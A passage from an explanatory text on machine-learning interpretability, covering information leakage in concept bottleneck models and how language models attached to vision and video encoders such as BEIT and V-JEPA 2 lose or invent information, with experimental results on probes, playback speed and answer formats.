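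Almudévar and colleagues also object to the usual way of intervening. Many bottlenecks pass on a raw score s, which the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts to a probability. A probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite raw score, so in the bird model Koh and colleagues inserted the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "present", and the 5th for "absent". Almudévar and colleagues argue that if the score also contains other information, the concept's value doesn't determine what the score should be, and replacing the score changes the other information too.

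Their remedy is to make each score predictable from its concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the raw score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The zebras' 0.97 and the tigers' 0.91 correspond to raw scores of about 3.5 and 2.3. With the noise alone, the score would distinguish zebras from tigers about 72 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. Pulling both raw scores to 3 would lower this to 50 percent.

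Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. A leak-free bottleneck can be accurate only if the concepts contain everything about the picture that matters for the answer, and real lists of concepts rarely do. Reptiles, for example, are hard to recognise from a list without "scales". When Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models on fewer concepts, the designs that limit leakage lost the most accuracy. The paper therefore proposes allowing *benign* leakage, which fills gaps in the list while leaving interventions effective. To get it, training also minimises the model's error when all the concepts have their true values.

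The paper replies that critics rarely define interpretability, so their claim is hard to test. It also notes that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain even a leak-free model's predictions. It accepts that leakage may make interventions fail when the data changes and can help a model learn misleading shortcuts, but it treats shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

Park's experiments offer evidence on whether interventions still work despite leakage. *Concept embedding models* represent each concept with a vector instead of the single number used in a standard bottleneck, which leaves much more room for leakage. In *Measuring What Matters*, these models had nearly twice the concept-task leakage of a standard bottleneck. Park also tested a *latent-class* layer, which lets a correction to one concept update the others. If a user says that a bird has a black crown,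 the model also raises its estimate for a black throat. The table gives accuracy averaged over the whole process of inserting true concept values, starting with the concepts whose predictions were least certain.

| | Birds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 87.5% | 79.1% | 44.3% |
| Rounded scores, latent classes | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |
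| Concept embeddings, latent classes | 99.3% | 87.2% | 53.3% |

The embeddings respond worse to corrections without latent classes, as the critics would expect, but with latent classes they do as well as rounded scores on birds and better on the other two datasets. So a design that allows a lot of leakage can still respond well to interventions, which supports Espinosa Zarlenga's view.

Concept embeddings can accept a correction and still carry information beyond the concept's label. For each concept, the model computes a "present" vector and an "absent" vector from the picture, and mixes them according to the concept's probability. Setting "striped" to present selects the "present" vector, but that vector still depends on the picture, so it can differ between a zebra and a tiger.

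This helps someone who wants a better classifier, but not someone who wants to know what the model responded to, because "striped: present" is the same report for both animals while the vector behind it differs. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that an incomplete list of concepts can't explain everything, but a leak-free bottleneck reveals the gap as lost accuracy, while a leaky one hides it. A separate *side channel* is a reasonable compromise. Kalampalikis and colleagues add one that carries information outside the named concepts, limit its influence during training, and measure how much the predictions rely on it. Koh and colleagues note that a side channel may also carry information about the named concepts, in which case correcting a concept's score no longer corrects everything the model infers about that concept.

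### Wrong scores without leakage

Preventing leakage does not guarantee correct scores. Suppose a concept layer learned "striped" from pictures of fabric and gives both zebras and tigers a score of 0.2. The score contains no hidden information about the species, but it is wrong for both animals.

Schmalwasser and colleagues studied this with simple drawings in which every object has a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. With 36 classes, guessing would be right 2.8 percent of the time. They froze a predictor, trained concept layers on different pictures or labels, and measured class accuracy in two ways. One used a final layer trained on the concept scores. The other used the correct rule for converting true concepts to classes, which can't adapt to faulty scores.

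| Training of the concept layer | Concepts correct on the task's pictures | Classes correct, trained final layer | Classes correct, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's pictures, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different pictures, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task's pictures, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task's pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
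| Task's pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The second row is a small version of the fabric example. The layer was 98 percent correct on the kind of pictures it had learned from, such as abstract patterns, but its scores were poor on the task's pictures. The trained final layer still learned to use those scores and classified everything correctly, so the usual measure of success, classification accuracy, would not have revealed the problem.

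Random labelling mistakes did little harm because they average out during training, but the concept layer learns systematic ones. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, for example, the layer learns to score water as "boat". Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, often failed to detect the concepts in these drawings. Its accuracy of 85 percent is probably that high only because each drawing lacks most of the concepts, so "absent" is usually the right answer. Grounding DINO had learned from natural photographs, and its labels for those might be better.

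In this work, a concept layer is "faithful" if its scores match the true concept labels for the task's pictures as closely as possible. The most faithful layer would therefore correct the predictor's mistakes where it could instead of reporting them, as would an interface trained on true labels in the vault.

The mismatch between pictures can at least be checked without concept labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell from the latent states whether a picture comes from the concept data or the task data. If its error rate is ε, they compute 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of their four sets of drawings, this number had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy, though four synthetic sets are a narrow basis. The check can't detect systematic labelling mistakes, and their measure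 for those needs true labels. That measure is the average correlation between labelling errors and the predictor's features, where lower is better. It placed Grounding DINO slightly ahead of CLIP, at 0.142 against 0.152, although Grounding DINO's scores had done far worse under the correct rule.

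## Feeding the predictor's features to a language model

An adapter passes the predictor's features to a language model, so users can ask any question instead of being limited to a concept bottleneck's list of concepts. But the language model has already learned a lot about the world in training, so it can give a sensible answer that depends little on the predictor.

### From patches to sentences

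A language model begins by looking up a vector for each word, or part of a word, in its input. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers. All later steps work on these vectors, so the model can also take in vectors that don't belong to any word. Merullo and colleagues used this to connect GPT-J to BEIT, the encoder that learned by filling in masked parts of images. Their method, LiMBeR, describes a picture in four steps:

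1. BEIT divides the picture into 196 patches and computes a list of 1,024 numbers, zᵢ, for each one.
2. A linear layer turns each list into 4,096 numbers, hᵢ = W zᵢ + b.
3. A program places the 196 new vectors at the start of GPT-J's input, where word vectors would normally go, and adds the words "A picture of".
4. GPT-J continues the text one word at a time.

Only W and b need training. For a picture with the caption t₁, …, tₘ, training minimises

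L = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | h₁, …, hₖ, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

where k is the number of vectors that stand for the picture. The training program works out how a small change in each vector would affect the probability of the next word, and adjusts W and b to make the caption more likely. GPT-J's own weights stay the same. Other systems also train on questions. The question then becomes part of the input, and usually only the words of the answer count towards the loss.

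For an ideal adapter, the probabilities of the single words multiply to p(t|z), as for any other ideal interface trained on descriptions.

### What to train and what to freeze

Designers have to choose how complex the adapter is, how many vectors it produces, and which of the two large models may change during training.

| | Adapter | Vectors per picture or clip | Predictor | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
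| Merullo and colleagues | One linear layer | 2 to 196 | Frozen | Frozen |
| Assran and colleagues | Small network | 4,096 to 9,216 | Frozen or trained | Trained |
| Kim and colleagues | Fixed rotation, then a small network | 1,024 | Frozen | Trained |

A linear adapter is the easiest to interpret. The one for BEIT has about 4.2 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-J, and can only compute weighted sums. If the captions are correct, BEIT's features must already be fairly close to something GPT-J can use. But GPT-J does a lot of computation on the adapter's output, so a correct word in a caption doesn't prove that a linear probe could have read the same property from BEIT's features.

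More vectors preserve more detail, such as where things are, but they take more computation. V-JEPA 2 produces so many that some versions of the adapter pool them, using a trained layer to summarise every four or eight vectors as one. Whatever the summary leaves out can't affect the answer, even if the predictor represents it clearly.

Training the language model doesn't change the predictor, but it gives the interface billions of adjustable weights. Like a large probe, the interface can then learn to compute things that the predictor didn't.

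Training the predictor is a more serious problem because it changes the latent state that the interface is supposed to report. If captions often mention colour, training can lower the loss by making a predictor that did not encode colour start to encode it. Afterwards, "a white flamingo" may be a faithful report of the latent state, but the original predictor never had that state.

In LiMBeR, Merullo and colleagues tested both the original BEIT and a copy further trained on image labels. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and gives more weight to informative words. On COCO, the original scored 22.3 and the retrained copy scored 51.0, close to CLIP's 54.9. The two had the same architecture, and the labels were for the image collection that BEIT had already learned from. The retrained copy is the better choice if the only goal is good captions, but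 its captions would reveal little about what BEIT had learned without labels.

Tuning the perceptual model doesn't always help. An ImageNet classifier scored 36.2 when frozen and 35.3 when tuned along with the adapter, but V-JEPA 2 gained slightly from tuning.

### Naming animals with and without language in training

LiMBeR mainly tested whether an encoder must be trained with language before a language model can use its features. Merullo and colleagues compared BEIT, which was trained without language, with the ImageNet classifier, CLIP, and an untrained network with the classifier's architecture. For each encoder, they trained a new linear layer for 15,000 steps on a dataset of about 3 million captioned web images.

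They then had GPT-J caption about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and counted a caption as correct if it named the right animal.

| | Right animal named | Closeness of wrong answers | Match in animals' properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet classifier | 43% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| BEIT | 13% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Untrained network | 0.4% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Animals picked at random | – | 0.76 | 0.71 |

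The second column shows how close the wrong word is to the right one in WordNet, the database of English that ImageNet's categories come from. A score of 1 means both words belong to the same entry. The last column compares the animals on 85 properties, such as claws, stripes and living in the jungle.

Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT passes on what an animal looks like and where it lives, but often not which animal it is. The WordNet figures support this only weakly, since BEIT's 0.80 is hardly better than the 0.76 for random animals. The property score is better evidence, although it also includes captions that named the right animal. A plot of the features also supports the conclusion, since BEIT's features group most clearly by attributes like habitat and flippers, while the other two encoders' features group most clearly by kind of animal.

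Accuracy varied widely between animals. With BEIT, GPT-J named 85 percent of horses, 77 percent of zebras and 75 percent of tigers, but 16 percent of giraffes and no giant pandas. The scoring was too strict. Six animals, all with two-word names such as "polar bear", scored zero with every encoder, probably because the scoring program looked up the words of a caption one at a time. This strictness lowers all the scores, but it doesn't explain why BEIT did so much worse than CLIP.

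The missing information may have been absent from BEIT's features, or the adapter may have failed to pass it on. Linear probes for particular objects usually did worse on BEIT's features than on the other models', which suggests that BEIT represents these categories less clearly. On CIFAR-100, though, the probe on BEIT's features scored 0.57 and the probe on the classifier's scored 0.47, where 1 is perfect. When a probe for BEIT was trained on web images like the adapter's instead of on COCO, its score for animals dropped by 0.3. So BEIT's features probably contain more about animals than the captions showed.

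The number of vectors per picture also varied, with CLIP supplying 144, BEIT 196 and the classifier only two. A shortage of vectors can't explain why BEIT did worse than the classifier, but the different counts still confound the comparison.

It is also debatable whether the classifier's advantage comes from language. It may come instead from how people sorted the training pictures into classes, since replacing the class names with numbers would have made no difference. Many ImageNet classes are animals, so the classifier was trained to tell animals apart, and BEIT was not.

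### Answers that don't need the picture

Merullo and colleagues also had GPT-J answer questions about pictures. Before each question, they gave it four examples, each with a picture, a question and an answer. For comparison, GPT-J answered the same questions without any pictures.

| Questions | No picture | Untrained network | BEIT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.0% | 37.4% | 31.7% | 40.3% |
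| "What animal is …" | 10.2% | 10.8% | 16.8% | 63.6% |
| "What sport is …" | 22.0% | 24.9% | 36.6% | 67.6% |
| "Is the …" | 64.1% | 64.8% | 58.9% | 61.1% |
| "How many …" | 33.6% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 23.3% |

GPT-J got 37 percent right without a picture because many questions have a predictable answer, such as "yes" or "2". It did worse with BEIT's features. Some useful information still got through, because the features clearly helped on questions about animals and sports. They lowered accuracy most on counting questions, where even CLIP's features lowered it. Perhaps the vectors disturbed GPT-J's guesses without conveying the number.

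Beating the blind baseline, which is the score without a picture, doesn't prove that the features carry learned knowledge of images. With no solved examples, GPT-J scored 20.6 percent without a picture, 24.9 percent with features from BEIT and 25.3 percent with features from the untrained network, which had learned nothing about images.

Captions have a similar problem, which Merullo and colleagues call "LM runoff". If the language model detects a beach in a picture, it may write "building a sandcastle" because those words often follow, even if it received no information about a sandcastle. This can happen because the model is trained to predict each word from both the picture's vectors and the words already written. Where the vectors contain nothing relevant, the prediction depends on the earlier words.

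Suppose 40 percent of captions beginning "a child on the beach" continue with "building a sandcastle", and no other continuation is as common. If the predictor doesn't detect sandcastles, the best the language model can do is give this continuation a probability of 40 percent for every such picture. A program that always writes the most likely continuation will then mention a sandcastle every time. The caption will be right for 40 percent of the pictures, and in those cases it will look as if the predictor had detected the sandcastle.

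Some of LiMBeR's answers can't have come from the picture. One question, which itself mentioned a little girl and her kite, was how many minutes it took her to make the kite fly. A photograph doesn't show this, but GPT-J's answer was about ten minutes with the untrained network and about five with BEIT.

Merullo and colleagues consider the problem limited because the captions recovered real information about images on several large datasets, though they accept that nobody can know its full extent. Their results show that information passes through the adapter, but can't show which words in a particular caption depend on that information.

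### V-JEPA 2 with a language model

By 2025, systems that answered questions about video mostly used image encoders trained on captions, applied to each frame separately. V-JEPA 2 is a video encoder trained without any language. Assran and colleagues connected it to a language model to answer questions about video and write that, to their knowledge, it was the first such encoder to be used this way.

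Training the combination took three stages. The first trained only the adapter, on captions for still images. The second also trained the language model, on large numbers of questions about images, and the third continued with captions and questions about videos. Still images were crucial for good results, although V-JEPA 2 is a video model. Repeating an image to make a motionless video lost fine detail, so images were cut into high-resolution tiles instead.

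The encoders were compared by training the same 7-billion-parameter language model with each one on 18 million examples, keeping the encoders frozen. The average below covers seven tests, including PerceptionTest, which has questions about memory and physics. TemporalBench tests understanding of changes over time. MVP uses pairs of almost identical videos and gives credit only if the model answers correctly for both, which makes it much harder to guess the answer from the question.

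| Frozen encoder | Learned from | Average | PerceptionTest | MVP | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images | 45.7 | 67.1 | 22.4 | 26.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with captions | 48.1 | 72.4 | 26.2 | 25.7 |
| Perception Encoder | Images with captions | 49.1 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video and images | 52.3 | 72.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 |

So an encoder doesn't need captions in its own training to do well here. This is a change from BEIT's failure in 2022, but captions may still help. Of the two encoders with the lowest averages, both of which process single frames, the one trained on captions scored 2.4 points higher. V-JEPA 2's lead probably comes from training on video, since it is largest on tests about time. The interface was also far more powerful than LiMBeR's, because the language model could adapt to the features. The comparison doesn't show how well V-JEPA 2 would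 do with a linear layer and a frozen language model.

Assran and colleagues built their best system with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and all 88.5 million examples. It averaged 59.5 on the seven tests. PerceptionLM, which combined Llama 3.1 with the caption-trained Perception Encoder, averaged 56.7. The V-JEPA 2 system scored higher on five tests, with its largest lead on TemporalBench (36.7 against 28.3). It scored lower on TVBench (60.6 against 63.5) and on MVBench, which favours information visible in a single frame (73.5 against 77.1).

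A correct answer on these tests might come from something V-JEPA 2 had computed, but the language model might also have inferred it from simpler features or guessed it from the question. The comparison with frozen encoders is more useful than the record scores for learning about V-JEPA 2 itself, because only the encoder differed.

Better features also don't guarantee better answers. In V-JEPA 2.1, Mur-Labadia and colleagues applied the training task at several depths of the encoder and improved how it handles still images. On the Something-Something test of hand movements, the new encoder scored 77.7 percent, slightly above the old one's 77.3. Meta joined it to Llama 3.1 as well, using 72.5 million examples. Kim and colleagues list the published scores of both systems:

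| | V-JEPA 2 | V-JEPA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| TVBench | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| TempCompass | 76.9 | 74.0 |
| TOMATO | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| MVP | 44.5 | 43.2 |

The newer system was better on the first two tests and worse on the other three, which all require attention to changes over time or to physical events. The amount of training data differed, but Kim and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2.1 also did worse on TOMATO and TemporalBench when Meta trained both systems in the same way. The new encoder may represent time less well, or captions and ordinary questions may not teach a language model to use the information about time in the features, as with playback speed, which a probe could read from V-JEPA's features but a language model couldn't. Outsiders can't examine Meta's two systems to find out, because Meta released only the encoders.

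### Predicting an embedding instead of words

VL-JEPA, which Chen and colleagues built on a frozen V-JEPA 2, also takes in a question along with the video features. Its middle network, made from layers of Llama 3.2, predicts the embedding of the whole answer instead of writing the answer word by word. To choose between possible answers, a program embeds each one and picks the one closest to the prediction. A separate decoder turns the prediction into a sentence only when someone wants to read it.

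This design is used because one question can have several good answers. If someone asks what will happen when they flip a light switch down, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both correct but share no words. A loss computed on words treats them as different targets, but a text encoder can place them close together.

Chen and colleagues compared a model trained to predict embeddings with one trained to predict words, using the same encoder and data for both. After 15 million examples, the embedding model had a CIDEr score of 14.8 for video captions, and the word model had 7.1. In classification, the right label was among the embedding model's top five guesses 41.0 percent of the time, compared with 27.2 percent for the word model. The embedding model also had half as many weights to train. This is good evidence for training models to predict embeddings, but both models used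 the Perception Encoder, which was trained on captions, so the comparison doesn't test V-JEPA 2's features.

The full VL-JEPA learned first from captions and then from a mixture that included 25 million question-and-answer examples. With 1.6 billion parameters, it scored 61.5 percent on GQA, a test of reasoning about everyday images, but it had to choose from a list of possible answers. LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, scored almost the same (62.0 percent). Chen and colleagues don't present VL-JEPA as a replacement for models that write text, which are better at reasoning and using tools.

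The design is useful for long videos because a program can monitor the predicted embedding and decode a new sentence only when the embedding changes. On videos of people doing practical tasks, this gave descriptions as good as those from decoding once a second, with about 2.85 times fewer sentences.

This approach doesn't remove the sandcastle problem. The middle network learns to match embeddings of captions, so a detail that usually goes with beaches can enter the prediction before the decoder writes anything. The decoder may then add more. There is also weak evidence that knowledge from Llama helps with the answers. In short training runs, Chen and colleagues replaced Llama's weights in the middle network with random ones. Accuracy on questions fell from 42.5 to 40.6 percent, while classification accuracy rose from 27.3 to 28.1 percent. These differences are small and could have other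 causes, but they would fit if Llama's knowledge of language helped mainly where an answer can be guessed.

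## Finding what the predictor knows and the interface leaves out

A language model that adds a sandcastle to every beach reports something the predictor never detected. The opposite fault is harder to notice, because a property can be present in the latent state without ever affecting the answers. Researchers look for such omissions by giving the same items to a probe and to the interface:

1. Choose a property whose correct value is known for every item, and work out what guessing would score.
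2. Train a linear probe for it on the predictor's frozen latent state.
3. Train more probes on the adapter's output and on the language model's internal states at several layers.
4. Ask the interface about the same items in words.
5. Find the stage where the score falls.

If the probe in step 2 does badly, the predictor may not represent the property, so the interface may not be leaving anything out. If that probe does well but the interface does badly, the information is lost somewhere between the point the probe reads and the interface's output, and the other probes show roughly where.

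### Losing the speed of a clip

Kim and colleagues followed this procedure for playback speed. Each of their 540 items shows the same clip twice, one copy above the other, and the question is whether the upper copy moves faster, slower or at the same speed. Both copies have the same number of frames, but the frames of the faster one span a longer stretch of the clip. Guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

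The tested model joins a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder to a small language model and was trained on captions and ordinary questions. A linear probe on the encoder's features was right 86.7 percent of the time, and a probe on the adapter's output 83.5 percent, so the adapter lost very little of the information. At the answer position, just before the language model replies, probes at different layers scored only 47 to 54 percent. The model's own answers were right 33.7 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the relative speed of the two copies, the model's answer did not change in 89 percent of cases.

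The loss therefore happens inside the language model. Most of the information about speed never reached the position where the model forms its answer, and the model didn't use the part that did. The rest may still have been present in the vectors for the clip. The lower probe scores at the answer position don't rule this out, because those probes read a single vector, while the earlier ones read a grid of vectors covering the whole clip.

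### Why captions don't teach speed

Training on captions teaches a language model to use speed only if speed helps predict the text. Most captions and questions name a few attributes of a clip, and a single frame is often enough to get them right. If people would write the same text for a fast and a slow version of a clip, p(t|z) is the same for both, and even an ideal interface would ignore the difference.

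The training data did contain speed words. In one version, 1.6 percent of the examples, or about 21,000 in the first 8,000 training steps, included a word such as "faster", "slower" or "time-lapse". The model trained on this version scored 36.1 percent on the speed items. Kim and colleagues think this is because nothing in those examples ties the answer to a change in speed. For example, if a caption says that a man "sprints quickly", the language model can infer "sprints" from his posture in one frame, and "quickly" from "sprints".

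### Clips that differ only in what the question asks

Their remedy is *counterfactual supervision*, training on transformed clips whose correct answers follow from the transformation. When a program reverses a public video of someone opening a rice cooker, the correct answer becomes "closing rice cooker". Mirroring a clip turns "to the left" into "to the right", and repeating a segment four times makes 4 the answer to a counting question. There are fourteen such constructions, including the one with two copies at different speeds. They need no new annotation, although those about actions reuse the videos' existing labels.

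The program also removes clues that could give the answer away. It shows each scene with every possible answer about equally often, so the objects and background don't predict which answer is right. It balances the answer options by length and by the probability the language model assigns to each one without the video. It replaces the frame times with evenly spaced ones, because the original times would reveal the speed.

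To see why this works, let z be the latent state for a clip and z′ the one for its transformed version, and suppose the correct answers are "faster" and "slower". Split the two states into a shared part c = (z + z′)/2 and a difference d = (z − z′)/2. If the interface's preference for "faster" over "slower" is a weighted sum g of the state, its scores for the two clips are m + δ and m − δ, where m = g·c and δ = g·d. The training loss for the pair is

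L = log(1 + e^−(δ + m)) + log(1 + e^−(δ − m))

For any fixed δ, the loss is lowest when m is 0, meaning the scene itself has no effect on the answer. With δ = 2, the loss is 0.25 when m is 0 and 0.71 when m is 2.

The argument assumes that training can change m without changing δ, which isn't always possible, so Kim and colleagues measured both in the trained models. They squared each and calculated δ's share of the total. For the speed items, this share was 2 percent after training on captions and questions alone, and 98 percent after they added the transformed clips, which made up about 6 percent of the training examples.

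| Speed items correct | Captions and questions | Transformed clips added |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the frozen encoder | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Probe on the adapter's output | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Probe at the answer position | 47–54% | 96% from layer 18 on |
| The model's answers | 33.7% | 92.8% |

In the right-hand column, the probe's score rises from one stage to the next, although later stages can't contain more information about the clip than the encoder's output. The adapter and the language model made the speed easier for the probe to read. A small fall between two stages likewise doesn't prove that information was lost.

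The finished models, called V-JEPA-LM, also do well on other tests. The 4-billion-parameter version averages 72.1 over twelve scores, compared with 61.1 for the best open model of that size and 64.8 for the best open model with 8 billion parameters. On the six tests for which Meta reported results for both its V-JEPA language models, V-JEPA-LM's 8-billion-parameter versions average 70.0 and 68.2, while Meta's models average 63.3 and 62.8. V-JEPA-LM was trained on only 4.5 million examples, a small fraction of what Meta used. It is weaker on tests that depend more on general knowledge. Its best score on NExT-QA, whose questions cover causes and the order of events, is 81.2, compared with 85.7 for the best open model.

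The labels describe what is true of the clip, so training rewards giving the best estimate of the truth rather than reporting V-JEPA's own conclusion, just as correct labels would in the vault example. The true speed is available because a program generated the clip. It is much less clear whether labels constructed this way can help with questions that people can't judge.

### Two encoders, two kinds of training

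The improvement might come from the encoder or from the new training examples. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues trained the same 2-billion-parameter design with V-JEPA and with SigLIP, each with and without the transformed clips. They also tried replacing the transformed clips with two other kinds of question about time. One kind, called arrow of time, asks only whether a video is playing forwards or backwards. The other uses existing human-annotated questions, such as what happens before or after an event. The table gives the results after 8,000 training steps.

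| Encoder | Added to captions and questions | Average of twelve scores | Speed questions from existing tests | The 540 speed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Nothing | 53.5 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| SigLIP | Transformed clips | 56.8 | 45.4 | 34.8 |
| V-JEPA | Nothing | 56.7 | 32.4 | 33.5 |
| V-JEPA | Arrow-of-time questions | 56.4 | 33.0 | 31.9 |
| V-JEPA | Annotated questions about time | 58.2 | 31.3 | 36.1 |
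| V-JEPA | Transformed clips | 61.2 | 65.3 | 91.5 |

Without the transformed clips, V-JEPA's better representation of speed didn't help on speed questions, and the two encoders did about equally badly. The model trained with arrow-of-time questions answered them correctly for 95.9 percent of unseen clips by the end of training, but on average it was no better at anything else. So adding just any question that requires attention to time isn't enough.

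With SigLIP, the score on the 540 items rose to 55.7 percent by the end of training, although a linear probe on SigLIP's features had reached only 36.4 percent. The language model had apparently learned to work out some of the speed by comparing frames. An interface can therefore answer correctly about something that isn't explicit in the predictor's latent state, and a probe score well below the interface's score is a sign that this may be happening.

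SigLIP's training with text isn't the only difference between it and V-JEPA. It also processes each frame separately, so a reversed video gives the same features in the opposite order. Two other video encoders help a little in separating these explanations. ViCLIP learned from video with text and processes frames together, while VideoMAE learned from video alone by filling in missing pixels. Kim and colleagues measured how consistently a transformation shifts the features in the same direction across videos:

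κ = ‖E[y·d]‖² / E‖d‖²

where E is the average over videos and y is 1 or −1 according to the direction of the change. κ is 1 if every video's features move by the same vector and about 0.001 if they move at random. For a change of speed it was 0.002 for SigLIP, 0.04 for ViCLIP, 0.08 and 0.17 for two sizes of V-JEPA, and 0.63 for VideoMAE. For reversal it was about 0.04 for both sizes of V-JEPA and close to the random level for ViCLIP and VideoMAE. These encoders also differ in their training data, so the most one can say is that neither processing frames together nor avoiding text accounts for V-JEPA's results by itself.

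### Has the model learned speed, or a trick?

A model trained on stacked copies of clips might learn something specific to stacked copies. The 540 items already partly guard against this, because their speed ratios (1.6, 2.5 and 4.0) don't occur in the training examples. Those examples have equal speeds, ratios up to 1.4, or ratios of 2 and 3. The 4-billion-parameter model was right at least 97 percent of the time on each new ratio, including 4.0, which is larger than any ratio in training.

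Kim and colleagues also built test clips in a different way, playing a short part of a clip and then the whole clip, or the reverse, so that the motion speeds up or slows down halfway through. No training example about speed was built this way. Their six models scored between 92.5 and 99.2 percent, compared with 19.4 to 51.9 percent for other open models. When they replaced every frame with the middle one, so that nothing moved, two of their models fell to about 38 percent on the full set of held-out tests, close to guessing. The same program generated the wording of these tests and the training questions, but the models also improved on tests that other people had written. On the speed questions in TOMATO, adding the transformed clips raised the score by 62.9 points.

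They then tested whether the answers depend on the part of the features that changes with speed. From 400 training clips, they found the eight directions in which the features move most when a clip plays twice as fast, and removed those directions from everything the language model received. This lowered accuracy from 98.9 to 65.7 percent on a test that includes accelerating clips played backwards. Removing random directions that carried as much of the signal lowered accuracy only to 97.2 percent. Both removals lowered the NExT-QA score from 74.0 to 73.2.

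This is good evidence that the answers depend on those eight directions, but they also depend on other information. Removing the directions lowered accuracy on the 540 items only from 98.7 to 91.5 percent. The directions captured less than half of the features' response to speed on other clips, so much of the information about speed remained after the removal. The language model may also compare features from different parts of the video, as it must have done with SigLIP.

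### The same loss with photographs

V-JEPA-LM isn't the only example. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared what can be read directly from four frozen image encoders with the answers of language models attached to them. In one task, one picture has a marked point, another has four, and the goal is to pick which of the four corresponds to the point in the first picture. For the direct readout, they compared the encoder's features at the marked points by cosine similarity and chose the closest match, which requires no training. They also gave each language model a blank image to get a blind baseline.

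| | DINOv2, direct | DINOv2, answers | DINOv2, blind | CLIP, direct | CLIP, answers | CLIP, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two photos of a scene (chance 25%) | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Same part on two different objects (chance 25%) | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Which object is closer (chance 50%) | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
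| Which picture has the same art style (chance 50%) | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |

Of the four encoders, CLIP and SigLIP were trained with text, DINOv2 on images alone, and the fourth on labeled ImageNet images. The language model's answers were worse than the direct readout for all four encoders on all six tasks, so training with text didn't prevent the loss. DINOv2 had the best direct readout on five of the six tasks but didn't lead to the best answers on any. Ranking encoders by how well a language model answers with them would therefore give a misleading idea of what they represent.

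As with speed, the adapter preserved the information. The same readouts worked about as well on its output and through most of the language model's layers. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning either the adapter or the encoder, which suggests that the language model was the main obstacle.

Sometimes the correct answer can be read from a middle layer of the language model, but the model gives a different one. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. One version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, at each layer to read the count. In 49.8 percent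 of the cases where the model gave the familiar count instead of the correct one, the probe at some middle layer gave the correct count a probability above one half before the familiar count became more probable at later layers. For a larger version of the model, the figure was 62.5 percent.

A similar pattern appears in LLaVA, whose encoder, CLIP, was trained with text. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) notes that Qwen's encoders were trained in-house, and they also learned with text. These results therefore concern what language models do with visual features, and they don't measure how much a predictor trained without text would represent.

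### When the answer format is the problem

A wrong answer may also mean only that the model couldn't use the format of the answer choices. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B to locate an object in each of 200 photographs by choosing from nine numbered positions. The model was right 68.5 percent of the time when the positions were described in words such as "top-left", but 20.0 percent of the time when they were given as pixel coordinates. Guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. The model replied with a single digit in both cases, and the prompt explained the coordinates.

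Putting the name next to each coordinate raised the score to 39.0 percent. To test whether the model used the coordinates, Frontera Del Valle attached the wrong names to them. The model chose the option with the correct coordinate 16.0 percent of the time and the one with the correct name 25.0 percent of the time. When the coordinates were on a scale from 0 to 999, as in Qwen3-VL's training, it chose the correct coordinate 45.0 percent of the time despite the wrong name.

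The answer format can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B did equally well with names, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B led by 39 points with pixels and Qwen3-VL-4B led by 54 points with the 0-to-999 scale. Errors in the scoring program can also make a model look worse than it is. One model appeared to be guessing at colours because it wrote "Green" with a capital letter and a space before it, while the program accepted only "green". Frontera Del Valle found five such errors in the project's scoring, all by reading what the models had written.

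Researchers should ask a question in more than one format before concluding that an interface leaves something out. For V-JEPA, the format is unlikely to be the main explanation. The model trained on captions and questions also did badly on speed questions from existing tests, which don't use stacked clips. And SigLIP's model still scored at chance on the 540 items after 8,000 steps of training that included the stacked format.

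### Did the probe find it or compute it?

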